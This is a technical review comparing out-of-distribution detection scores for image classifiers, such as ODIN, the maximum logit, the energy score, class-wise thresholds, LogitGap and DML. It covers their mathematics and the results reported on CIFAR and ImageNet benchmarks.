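The detector moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the top probability, then computes the score on the altered image. To first order, log p_max rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. ID images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same softmax score, so the perturbation raised their scores more. If ε is too large, the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse. The step requires a backward pass and a second forward pass, whereas MSP needs only one forward pass.

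The experiments covered ten temperatures between 1 and 1,000 and 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004. The settings were selected on 1,000 images held out from each OOD set and tested on the rest. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the selected temperature was 1,000 for every OOD set.

ODIN's gains depended heavily on the OOD set. For a DenseNet convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN raised the AUROC from 94.1% to 98.5% against resized Tiny ImageNet images, but only from 89.0% to 89.8% against CIFAR-100. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 76.1% to 76.7%.

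Another test split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 as OOD images. The DenseNet's AUROC rose from 76.6% to 77.8%, but the selected temperature was 1, so temperature scaling contributed nothing. This may be because the lower-ranked logits were as spread out for OOD images as for ID images, in which case removing the effect of U2 brings no benefit. In one pair of images, the network gave similar logits to an apple from the training classes and a red pepper from the held-out classes, and both had second and third logits close to the first.

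*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reintroduced U1 in 2025 under the name LogitGap. Its basic score is the same formula, the average difference between the largest logit and the others. The paper then restricts the average to the N largest logits, by default a fifth of the classes. It also gives a proof that LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than that of the softmax score when the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). The proof does not cover the ordinary softmax, which has a temperature of 1. Any advantage must also disappear as the temperature rises because, by ODIN's expansion, the two scores come to rank inputs the same way.

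On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the paper reports AUROCs of 88.01% for LogitGap, 87.19% for MSP, 86.31% for the maximum logit and 82.18% for ODIN. ODIN's temperature scaling alone should score close to MSP and the maximum logit, so its input perturbation probably caused most of the loss. If LogitGap used its default of a fifth of the classes, N was 2 and the score was the gap between the two largest logits. MSP approaches the same ranking at very low temperatures, whereas ODIN recommends high ones.

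### The maximum logit and large numbers of classes

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit because they expected MSP to fail when a network has many similar classes. ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, has many similar classes, while CIFAR-10 has few. If a familiar object is hard to classify exactly, a network may divide its probability among several similar classes. MSP is then low, which wrongly suggests that the image is out-of-distribution. The maximum logit can stay high, as it did for the dog in the example above.

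On CIFAR-10, they found little difference between the two scores. The average AUROC over several OOD sets was 90.22% for the maximum logit and 90.08% for MSP. They then trained a 50-layer ResNet on either ImageNet-1K or Places365, which contains 365 kinds of scene. The training data included none of the OOD sets.

| Training set | OOD set | MSP, AUROC (%) | Maximum logit, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
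| Places365 | computer-generated blobs | 72 | 98 |
| Places365 | Textures | 65 | 79 |
| Places365 | Places69, other scenes | 61 | 64 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 80 | 87 |
| ImageNet-1K | Places365 | 79 | 83 |
| ImageNet-1K | LSUN, scenes | 75 | 77 |
| ImageNet-1K | computer-generated blobs | 80 | 79 |

For Places365, replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC over five OOD sets from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of this gain came from the blobs. On Places69, the set most like the training images, the gain was only three points. The ImageNet network did slightly worse on the same blobs with the maximum logit than with MSP. The benefit therefore depends on more than the number of classes.

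Hendrycks and colleagues tested their explanation with a second method, KL matching. They averaged the softmax probabilities of the validation images assigned to each class, which gave one typical probability vector per class. A new image's anomaly score is its divergence from the nearest of these vectors, so an image that divides its probability among similar classes in the usual way gets a low score. The method's average AUROC on Places365 was 85.8%, the same as for the maximum logit. KL matching uses only softmax probabilities, so those probabilities contain enough information to reach this average. MSP did poorly because it used only the largest one.

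The same paper applied the scores to individual pixels in driving scenes to find unfamiliar kinds of objects. The AUROC rose from 87.7% with MSP to 89.3% with the maximum logit on simulated street images, and from 87.7% to 92.6% on real driving images. MSP gave many false alarms along the edges of familiar objects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but do not separately test, that this happens because the highest logit passes from one class to another there, in a "hand-off". If the logits for road and pavement go from 8 and 6 to 8 and 8, and then to 6 and 8, the maximum stays at 8, while MSP drops from 0.88 to 0.50 and recovers.

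Networks that can assign several labels to one image are a clearer case. Such a network should give a photograph of a dog on a sofa high logits for both "dog" and "sofa", but after a softmax the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects each, the maximum softmax probability gave an AUROC 19.6 points lower than the maximum logit.

Later results for ordinary ImageNet classifiers do not support a general advantage for the maximum logit. Shijo and colleagues compared the scores on six pretrained networks, averaging over six OOD sets:

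| Network | MSP, AUROC (%) | Maximum logit, AUROC (%) | Energy score, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.70 | 74.76 | 73.90 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.64 | 83.17 | 83.61 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.87 | 79.06 | 75.96 |
| Vision Transformer | 85.85 | 83.21 | 81.38 |
| Swin Transformer | 83.68 | 83.56 | 82.18 |
| Eva | 87.98 | 87.58 | 86.92 |
| Average | 82.12 | 81.89 | 80.66 |

MSP has the highest AUROC on five of the six networks. On MobileNetV3, the maximum logit beats it by 5.5 points and the energy score by slightly more. When measured by FPR95, however, the maximum logit beats MSP on every network except ResNet-50d. The networks differ in size, design and training, and the comparison does not show which of these changes the ranking. The number of classes cannot be the cause, because all six networks have the same 1,000 classes.

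The lower-ranked logits give a more direct explanation. Shijo and colleagues tried both adding the other 999 logits to the maximum and subtracting them from it. Subtracting worked better for ResNet-50d and adding worked better for MobileNetV3, which matches the results for MSP and energy. Useful logits can also rank far below the maximum. For Eva, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated ID from OOD images about as well as the largest did, while the ID and OOD values of the 2nd and 350th overlapped heavily.

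The same paper proposes ATLI, a score that starts with the maximum logit and adds or subtracts each of about 100 selected lower-ranked logits. It chooses the ranks and signs using artificial OOD data, some of it made by blending pairs of training images. ATLI's average AUROC is 86.86%, five points above that of the maximum logit, but it requires training images and a tuning step.

MSP also outperformed the energy score in experiments with CLIP. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* used similarities between an image and the class names as logits, with ImageNet as the ID set. The average AUROC was 77.15% for MSP, 76.96% for the maximum logit and 74.8% for the energy score. OOD images tended to have a lower maximum logit and higher logits for the remaining classes. The energy score treats higher logits for those classes as evidence that an image is ID,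 when here they suggest it is OOD.

### The energy score and its results

Liu and colleagues illustrate their argument for energy with one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image, both given to a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The top softmax probability is 1.00 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, while the negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. They conclude that the softmax obscures a difference that is clear in the logits.

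The example is weaker evidence for energy than it looks, because MSP also ranks this pair correctly for AUROC, giving the CIFAR-10 image the higher score. Because log MSP = z_max − energy score, the maximum logits must have been about 11.19 and 7.10. The maximum logit would therefore have separated the two images just as widely as energy, so the example gives no reason to prefer energy to the maximum logit.

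Their broader results do favour energy over MSP, though less in AUROC than in FPR95. Averaged over six OOD sets, switching from MSP to energy raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC from 90.90% to 91.88% and lowered its FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. For the CIFAR-100 network, average AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%. With SVHN as the OOD set, the CIFAR-10 network had a worse AUROC with energy than with MSP (90.96% compared with 91.89%) but a better FPR95 (35.59% compared with 48.49%).

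The maximum logit shows the opposite pattern in the earlier results for this pair, perhaps partly because of the convention for FPR95. Liu and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so the ID images with the lowest scores determine the threshold. Under MSP, these include images between similar classes, and energy gives such images higher scores. With OOD as the positive class, the OOD images with the highest scores determine the threshold, and a few OOD images with large logits can raise FPR95 more. The networks also differ, so this explanation is a conjecture.

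Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the energy score. If a model assigns each image x a density proportional to the exponential of its energy score, a higher score means a more likely image. They argue that MSP lacks this property because its logarithm is the maximum logit minus the energy score, and both tend to be higher for ID images. But training with cross-entropy does not ensure that the energy score follows the true density of the images. Adding any number c(x) to all the logits of image x raises its energy score by c(x) without changing the loss. The same classifier is therefore compatible with many densities, and experiments are needed to show whether a particular network's energy score is useful.

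Temperature has the opposite effect on energy from its effect on MSP. With a temperature, the energy score becomes T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T), which lies between z_max and z_max + T log K. As T approaches zero, it approaches the maximum logit. For large T, the expansion used for ODIN gives:

T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T) ≈ T log K + mean logit

The first term is the same for every image, so at high temperatures the energy score ranks images by their mean logit. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000 and found that those above 1 made detection worse, so they recommended T = 1.

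The mean logit is a poor score in other experiments too. On their multi-label networks, Hendrycks and colleagues measured AUROCs of 47.9% on PASCAL VOC and 55.5% on MS-COCO for the mean logit, compared with 90.9% and 90.3% for the maximum logit. At a high temperature, MSP subtracts this uninformative mean from the maximum logit, while the energy score keeps only the mean.

Liu and colleagues also used energy during training, adding a loss that pushes the energies of ID images and auxiliary outliers apart. Without such training, the score depends on the logits of an ordinary classifier, which may have different offsets for different classes. *TriScore* (2026), which combines energy with two other signals, argues that the raw energy score mixes these fixed offsets with evidence about the image. It therefore estimates the average logit of each class on ID images and subtracts these averages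 before computing the energy.

This correction can change how the energy score orders images, unlike a shift shared by all the logits. For example, the first class in a two-class network might have an average logit of 1 and the second an average of 0. An image with logits of 7 and 0 has an energy score of 7.00, and one with logits of 0 and 6.5 has a score of 6.50. Subtracting the averages gives scores of 6.00 and 6.50, so the second image now ranks higher.

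## Scores built from the logits of individual classes

A CIFAR-10 network has one logit for "ship", and an AUROC reported for "ship" can mean any of three things:

- A fixed-class AUROC uses the ship logit as the score for every image, whatever class the network predicts.
- A true-class AUROC uses an ordinary score, such as the maximum logit, and compares the ID images that really show ships with all the OOD images.
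- A predicted-class AUROC also uses an ordinary score, but compares only those ID and OOD images that the network classifies as ships.

### What each per-class AUROC measures

A fixed-class AUROC can be close to 0.5 even if the network separates ID from OOD images well. Only a tenth of CIFAR-10 test images show ships. Suppose every ship image has a higher ship logit than every OOD image, but the other ID images have a higher ship logit than OOD images half the time. The AUROC is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With 100 classes, the same reasoning gives 0.505.

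The value can even fall below 0.5, because a good classifier gives a dog a very low ship logit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that, for a CIFAR-10 network, the logits of classes other than the predicted one averaged −0.12 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.84 on SVHN images. If the ID images without ships had the higher ship logit in only 40% of their comparisons with OOD images, the fixed-class AUROC would be 0.46. Even then, the ship logit may separate real ships from house numbers among the images that the network classifies as ships.

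True-class AUROCs have a simple relation to the overall AUROC. Every ID image has exactly one true class, so every pair of an ID and an OOD image belongs to exactly one class. With π_c for the share of ID images in class c:

AUROC = Σ_c π_c × AUROC_c

If the classes are equally large, the overall AUROC is the plain average of the per-class values. An overall AUROC of 0.90 could therefore come from nine classes at 0.93 and one at 0.63, which is a good reason to report the per-class values separately.

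AUROCs for single classes are less precise than those for the full test set. At an AUROC of 0.90 against SVHN, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.16 points for 10,000 in-distribution images, 0.31 points for the 1,000 test images of one CIFAR-10 class, and 0.9 points for the 100 test images of one CIFAR-100 class. With a hundred classes, the lowest AUROC will be low partly by chance.

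Predicted-class AUROCs do not average to the overall AUROC, because they leave out all pairs in which the two images have different predicted classes. If the network's predictions for ID images are spread evenly over ten classes, only a tenth of all pairs share a predicted class. Four images show how much the other pairs can matter:

| Image | Predicted class | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ID | ship | 14 |
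| OOD | ship | 10 |
| ID | cat | 8 |
| OOD | cat | 4 |

Within each predicted class, the ID image has the higher score, so both predicted-class AUROCs are 1. The overall AUROC is 0.75 because the OOD image classified as a ship scores higher than the ID image of a cat. Corrections for class differences are meant to rank pairs like this one correctly.

### One threshold for classes with different logits

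Suppose the maximum logits of correctly classified ships and cats follow normal distributions with means of 14 and 8, both with standard deviation 2. With equal numbers of each, a threshold that rejects 5% of these ID images lies at about 5.4. It rejects one cat in ten and almost no ships. If cats then make up nine out of ten images, the false alarm rate rises to 9% with the same network and threshold.

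Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect in trained networks and proposed a separate threshold for each predicted class. With ŷ for the predicted class, their rule accepts an image as ID if:

z_max ≥ τ_ŷ

The threshold τ_c is the 5th percentile of the maximum logit among ID images that the network assigns to class c. In the invented example, the thresholds are 10.7 for ships and 4.7 for cats, and each rejects 5% of the ID images assigned to its class.

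The table gives their results for the maximum logit. The middle column lists the lowest and highest per-class false alarm rates when a single threshold is set to reject 5% of all ID images. The last two columns give the average share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts.

| Network | False alarms by class, one threshold | OOD accepted, one threshold | OOD accepted, class-wise thresholds |
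|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.5–8.8% | 39% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 1.7–11.1% | 39% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0–16.2% | 73% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0–17.5% | 72% | 69% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 3.3–9.0% | 8% | 8% |

Some of the spread for CIFAR-100 is due to chance. With about 100 test images per class, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.2 points between classes, compared with the 3.0 points measured for the WideResNet. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, sampling accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.9 points, so most of that spread reflects real differences between classes.

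With class-wise thresholds, the reported false alarm rates of the CIFAR-10 classes all lie between 5.0% and 5.1%. Even with perfect thresholds, sampling error would make the rates vary more than this on new images. The thresholds were almost certainly fitted to the test images, so the rates would be less even in use. The paper warns that a class with few examples is hard to calibrate. With 100 images in a class, only five lie below the 5th percentile.

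Using class-wise thresholds to even out false alarm rates across classes can worsen detection. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, replacing the single threshold with class-wise ones raised the share of SVHN images accepted as in-distribution from 35% to 41%. Across 19 OOD sets, the share rose on 18 and stayed the same on one. A plausible reason is that many OOD images are assigned to classes with low typical logits, where the new threshold is more lenient. For the CIFAR-100 networks, however, the share fell on average.

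Guarrera and colleagues also argue that a single threshold makes a detector easier to attack. Someone who knows which class causes the most false alarms could flood the system with images of that class until the operators make the detector less sensitive. Random changes in the mix of classes had a milder effect in their simulations, moving the overall false-alarm rate by about one percentage point from its 5% target. A one-point increase still means a fifth more false alarms, which matters because nearly all inputs are ID in most applications.

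### Standardised max logits

Class-wise thresholds give a yes-or-no decision. For AUROC the detector needs one score that is comparable across classes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, obtain one by measuring how unusual the maximum logit is for its predicted class:

SML = (z_max − μ_ŷ) / σ_ŷ

Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the maximum logit over the training examples that the network assigns to class c.

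Take an image that the network classifies as a ship with a logit of 10, and another that it classifies as a cat with a logit of 9. The maximum logit ranks the ship as more familiar. With the class means of 14 and 8 and deviations of 2 from the earlier example:

- The ship scores (10 − 14)/2 = −2, and only about 2% of real ships score lower.
- The cat scores (9 − 8)/2 = 0.5, and about 69% of real cats score lower.

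The "ship" is therefore much more suspicious than the "cat". If the logits of every class follow a normal distribution, a threshold of −1.645 on the standardised score gives the same decisions as the class-wise thresholds at 5%. If the distributions have different shapes, the two methods can give different decisions.

Standardising subtracts the same number from the scores of all images with the same predicted class and divides by the same positive number, so it cannot change the order of those images. The AUROC within each predicted class therefore stays the same, and any change in the overall AUROC comes from pairs of images with different predicted classes. In the table of four images, subtracting means of 14 and 8 raises the overall AUROC from 0.75 to 1.

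Standardising by class can also lower the AUROC. If most OOD images are classified as cats with a logit of about 7, their standardised score is −0.5. That is higher than the −1 of a real ship with a logit of 12, although the raw logits ranked this pair correctly. Standardising helps if OOD images have lower logits than is normal for their predicted class, and hurts if they gather in classes where low logits are normal. The SVHN result for class-wise thresholds suggests that the second case is possible on CIFAR-10.

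Another weakness is that the averages come from training images. A CIFAR network that fits its training images of cats almost perfectly may give them much larger logits than new ones, and the difference may vary by class. Computing the averages from held-out images would avoid this bias.

Jung and colleagues developed the score for road scenes, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. Common classes such as road had different logit ranges from rare ones such as train, and unexpected objects classified as road could score higher than real trains. On a public set of photographs with obstacles on the road, their full method reached an FPR95 of 21.5%, compared with 44.9% for the maximum softmax probability. The full method also corrects scores at the edges of objects and smooths them over neighbouring pixels. A CIFAR classifier cannot use either step because it gives one prediction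 per image, so these results do not show how standardising alone would affect its performance.

### Comparing all the logits with a class's usual pattern

An input can have a normal top logit but an abnormal set of logits. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, give an example in which a network trained on handwritten digits classified a picture of clothing as a 2. The picture resembled real 2s more closely when compared on the logit for 2 alone than on the logits for 0, 2 and 8 together.

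OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, compares the whole logit vector z with the average vector m_c of each class's correctly classified training images. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances within each class. In a simplified form, the calculation is:

d_c = ‖z − m_c‖

F_c = 1 − exp(−(d_c/λ_c)^κ_c)

ẑ_c = z_c × (1 − a_c F_c)

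ẑ_unknown = Σ_c a_c F_c z_c

F_c is close to 1 if the image is unusually far from class c, and λ_c and κ_c are the fitted parameters. The weight a_c is 1 for the top class and falls with rank, reaching zero after a chosen number of classes. OpenMax moves part of the leading logits to an extra "unknown" class, then applies the softmax to all K + 1 values.

For logits of 10, 2 and 0, suppose F is 0.6 for the top class and only that class has a non-zero weight. The top logit drops to 4, and the unknown class gets a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.86. If F were 0.1, the top logit would drop to 9, and the unknown class would get a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.0003.

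KL matching works with probabilities instead. With p for an image's softmax probabilities and d_k for the typical probability vector, or template, of class k, its anomaly score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the closest template:

min_k Σ_j p_j log(p_j / d_kj)

The table compares both methods with the two simplest scores. The values are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups of OpenOOD v1.5. Most of the values come from Zhang and colleagues.

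| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 79.7 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 | 89.6 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| KL matching | 79.2 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 76.2 |

OpenMax roughly matches the simple scores on CIFAR-10's near-OOD group but is four to five points worse on CIFAR-100's. KL matching is eight to nine points worse than the simple scores on CIFAR-10. Where the table gives a standard deviation over three training runs, it is at most 0.9 points, so chance does not explain gaps of this size.

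The formula for KL matching may explain this. Suppose the template for ships is 0.97 for ship, 0.02 for airplane and 0.01 for truck. An image with exactly these probabilities has a divergence of 0. An image that the network assigns to ship with near certainty has a divergence of about −log 0.97 ≈ 0.03, so KL matching scores it as more anomalous. Most CIFAR-10 test images get a top probability very close to 1, so an OOD image with a slightly lower top probability, and the rest spread over classes as in the template, can score as less anomalous than they do.

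The penalty for certainty also differs between classes. If the cat template has only 0.90 for cat, every confidently classified cat gets a divergence of about 0.11, while a ship gets 0.03. KL matching thus reintroduces the kind of offset between classes that standardised max logits remove. OpenMax has a related problem, since a ship with a logit of 18 is as far from a class mean of 14 as a ship with a logit of 10, if their other logits are equal. With the maximum logit as the score, only the lower value suggests that an image is out-of-distribution.

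Templates are more useful with many classes, because the way an image divides its probability among them is more informative. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 76.6% for KL matching, slightly above the maximum softmax probability (76.0%) and the maximum logit (76.5%). Even on CIFAR-100, whether KL matching beats the maximum softmax probability depends on the OOD set. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists 79.3% for KL matching against SVHN, about a point above the maximum softmax probability, but 73.9% against CIFAR-10, 4.6 points below it.

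Raina and Schmah replace class averages with individual training images. Let d be the Euclidean distance from an image's logit vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among all training images, and d_c the same distance within class c only. Their anomaly score is:

d + min_c d_c − (average of d_c over the other classes)

This score is high for images that are far from all training data or about equally far from several classes. Combined with logits averaged over many sampled versions of a network, it had the best average AUROC on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, with a network pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted on 5,000 images, the maximum of the averaged logits did better than every more elaborate score tested. Its AUROC was 93.0% against SVHN and 84.8% against CIFAR-100, compared with 91.4% and 82.8% for the maximum logit of a single network.

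### LogitGap and the choice of how many logits to use

Other scores ignore class names and sort the logits by size. With z_(1) for the largest logit, z_(2) for the next and so on, LogitGap is:

LogitGap_N = z_(1) − (1/(N − 1)) × (z_(2) + … + z_(N))

If N equals the number of classes K, LogitGap is the quantity U1 that determines ODIN's ranking at very high temperatures. LogitGap also allows a smaller N.

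The choice of N changes what LogitGap measures. With N = 2, the score is the top logit minus the second-highest. Raising N to K gives the full LogitGap, which ranks images almost exactly as the maximum logit does in a network trained with the OpenOOD recipe, because the mean logit of such a network should be close to zero.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports these AUROCs in per cent:

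| Score | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.19 | 91.46 | 78.47 | 78.42 |
| Maximum logit | 86.31 | 91.69 | 79.21 | 81.65 |
| LogitGap | 88.01 | 92.10 | 79.43 | 81.07 |

LogitGap has the highest AUROC in three of the four columns, but it leads the better of the two older scores by at most 0.8 points. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the lead is 0.4 points, less than half the standard deviation of the maximum logit's AUROC across training runs. GEN, a score computed from the highest softmax probabilities, reaches 91.97% on the same pair, so a result like this doesn't require raw logits.

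The LogitGap paper describes the network as a ResNet-50, but its averages for the older scores match the ResNet-18 results of Zhang and colleagues. Those rows were probably copied from OpenOOD. If LogitGap ran on a different network, part of the difference in AUROC comes from the network.

The paper's average logits raise the same question. For CIFAR-10 images, the maximum logit averages 9.02 and the remaining logits average −0.12, which implies a mean of 0.79 over all ten classes. For SVHN, averages of 5.51 and 0.84 imply a mean of 1.31. The OpenOOD recipe should bring both means close to zero. Either this network used a different training recipe, or the average for the remaining logits covers only the N highest logits, as the symbol in the table suggests.

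The paper gives two ways to choose N. The fixed choice is a fifth of the classes for large class lists and half for sets with ten or twenty classes, so N would be 5 for CIFAR-10. The adaptive choice needs about 100 ID images, and it creates artificial OOD examples by mixing the features of images from different classes, sometimes with added noise. It then selects the N at which the average of the runner-up logits, z_(2) to z_(N), is highest for the artificial examples relative to the ID images. This criterion compares only averages, but AUROC also depends on how widely the scores spread.

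On ImageNet with CLIP, the adaptive method used 88 of the 1,000 logits instead of the fixed 200, which raised the average AUROC from 79.23% to 79.41%. Squaring the gaps before averaging gave 79.77%, and taking exponentials or square roots gave values in between. These gains are small compared with basic LogitGap's two-point lead over the maximum softmax probability in the same test. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, that lead was only 0.03 points, with 84.65% for LogitGap and 84.62% for the maximum softmax probability.

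Using more logits helps only up to a point. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, LogitGap's FPR95 was worst when N, the number of logits used, was very small or very large, and was fairly stable for N between 20 and 50. The lowest-ranked logits belong to classes that have little to do with the image, and their values overlap heavily for ID and OOD images, so including them adds noise to the average.

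ATLI, the adaptive score of Shijo and colleagues, does not assume that the useful logits are the highest ones or that they should all be subtracted:

ATLI = z′_(1) + (1/|M|) × Σ_{i∈M} s_i z′_(i)

Each z′_(i) is the i-th largest logit minus its mean over the training images, divided by its standard deviation. M is the set of selected ranks, and s_i is +1 if the logit at rank i tends to be higher for ID images and −1 if it tends to be lower. Because the logits are standardised by rank rather than by class, the standardisation does not correct for ships having larger logits than cats.

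To select M, the method computes AUROC minus FPR95 for each rank on ID training images and artificial OOD examples, and keeps the best ranks. Removing the blended training images from the artificial examples, leaving only randomly sampled features, lowered ATLI's average AUROC from 86.86% to 77.18%. ATLI worked as well with 1,000 training images as with 100,000.

Detection improved substantially when a few selected logits were added to the maximum logit, but declined on almost all networks as the share of logits grew further. The choice of ranks mattered less for AUROC. Always using the 10th to 80th largest logits gave 86.75%, though Shijo and colleagues picked this range after looking at AUROCs on one of the test sets. FPR95 differed more, at 50.2% for the fixed range and 47.8% for the adaptive choice.

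The tests covered only ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, the usual setting, a tenth of the logits, would select only one of the ten, so there would be nothing to average.

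## Why unfamiliar images get smaller logits, and when they do not

The maximum logit is a useful score only if images of unknown classes usually get a smaller one, and nothing in cross-entropy training asks for that. Each logit is a dot product of weights and features plus a bias, w_k · h + b_k, and the dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and on the angle θ_k between them:

z_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ_k + b_k

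The cosine is 1 if the features point along the weight vector and 0 if they are perpendicular to it. The weight length ‖w_k‖ and the bias b_k are the same for every image. So if two images have the same predicted class, their maximum logits can differ only because the length of their features, ‖h‖, or the cosine differs.

### Losing on length, on angle or on neither

Suppose every weight vector has length 1 and the biases are zero. The table compares one ID image with four invented OOD images:

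| Image | Feature length | Largest cosine | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 12 | 0.75 | 9 |
| OOD, short features | 7 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| OOD, poor angle | 12 | 0.45 | 5.4 |
| OOD, long features but poor angle | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| OOD, neither | 12 | 0.8 | 9.6 |

A short feature vector means that few of the network's feature detectors respond, or that they respond weakly. A small cosine means that the features form a mixture that fits no single class. The maximum logit ranks the first two OOD images correctly and the last two incorrectly. The cosine alone would detect the fourth image in the table, but no combination of length and cosine can detect the fifth without also rejecting the ID image or others like it.

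Doubling the length of an image's feature vector doubles every logit, apart from the bias term, so it has the same effect on the softmax as halving the temperature. An image with a long feature vector can therefore get a top probability close to 1 even if its cosines with the class weights favour one class only slightly.

### Decoupling MaxLogit

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well each part works alone. Their MaxCosine score is the largest cosine, and their MaxNorm score is the feature length. They leave out the weight lengths because these become almost equal across classes by the end of training. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over SVHN and five other far-OOD sets. Each column is for a different training loss. Focal loss gives more weight to images the network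 classifies poorly, and centre loss adds a term that pulls each image's features towards the average of its class.

| Score | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Centre loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.21 | 82.06 | 74.92 |
| Maximum logit | 80.96 | 80.18 | 78.98 |
| MaxCosine | 81.78 | 81.52 | 78.96 |
| MaxNorm | 56.93 | 43.85 | 64.88 |
| Decoupled score (DML) | 82.34 | 83.14 | 80.34 |

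The cosine alone does about as well as the maximum logit or slightly better, while feature length is a weak score. With focal loss, the AUROC of feature length falls below 50%, so the OOD image had the longer feature vector in more than half of the pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image.

The maximum logit multiplies the two parts, which fixes their relative influence. Zhang and Xiang's decoupled score adds them with an adjustable weight λ:

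DML = λ × MaxCosine + MaxNorm

Zhang and Xiang first divide each part by its sum over ID data to bring the two to a common scale. In the invented example, dividing by typical ID values of 0.75 and 12 gives the same ranking as dividing by the sums. With λ = 3, the ID image scores 3 + 1 = 4, and the OOD image with long features but a poor angle scores 2 + 1.67 = 3.67, so the order is right. With λ = 1, the scores are 2 and 2.33, and the order is wrong again. They choose λ by how well the score detects images of random noise, so they need no real OOD images.

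Zhang and Xiang's supplement gives AUROCs for the individual dataset pairs, again in per cent and for the same type of network:

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.32 | 90.85 | 75.90 | 77.17 |
| Maximum logit | 84.70 | 91.02 | 76.88 | 83.67 |
| DML | 87.91 | 92.00 | 77.76 | 83.85 |
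| DML+ | 91.36 | 99.38 | 76.69 | 96.51 |

DML beats the better of the two simple scores on all four pairs, but never by more than one point. The results are averages over ten runs, given without standard deviations. FPR95 got slightly worse on average for both CIFAR networks. On cropped scene photographs, the CIFAR-100 network's AUROC fell from 92.86% with the maximum logit to 87.57% with DML. Length probably carried useful information about those images.

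DML+ trains two networks, one with focal loss and one with centre loss, and takes the cosine (MaxCosine) from the first and the length (MaxNorm) from the second. Both use a cosine classifier, which computes its logits during training from the angles alone, multiplied by a constant. The gains on SVHN are large, but for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, DML+ scores slightly below the ordinary maximum logit.

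In the same experiments, the cosine did not detect OOD images better than feature length in every network. In the cosine-classifier network with centre loss, MaxNorm reached 89.85% on the six far-OOD sets and MaxCosine only 77.40%. Zhang and Xiang suggest that an ordinary classifier can cut its loss by lengthening the features of easy images, which spreads out the lengths of ID images and makes length a poor score. Longer features do not lower a cosine classifier's loss, and centre loss makes the lengths within a class more alike. Their finding that the cosine matters more than length therefore applies to networks with an ordinary last layer, and for those networks they report no separate MaxCosine results on the near-OOD pairs. In the cosine-classifier networks with focal loss, MaxCosine reached 81.36% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 74.56% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, both below the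 results for the maximum logit in the ordinary networks.

Later work shows that some measures of feature size are much better than length. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply all the logits of an image by one factor before computing the energy score:

S = (sum of all features / sum of the strongest features)²

Suppose a network has ten features, and the method multiplies the logits by the square of the sum of all ten divided by the sum of the strongest two. An image with feature values 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 gets a factor of (10/4)² = 6.25. One with 5, 3, 1, 1 and six zeros gets (10/8)² = 1.56, although its feature vector is longer (6.0 compared with 3.7). The method therefore lowers the scores of images that activate a few features very strongly, relative to other images. On the same six OOD sets as in Zhang and Xiang's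 averages, with a DenseNet, Djurisic and colleagues report an average AUROC of 97.40% for CIFAR-10 and 90.78% for CIFAR-100, compared with 94.57% and 81.19% for the plain energy score. Because the factor multiplies all of an image's logits equally, it leaves their relative sizes unchanged, and the whole gain comes from how the method sets their overall size.

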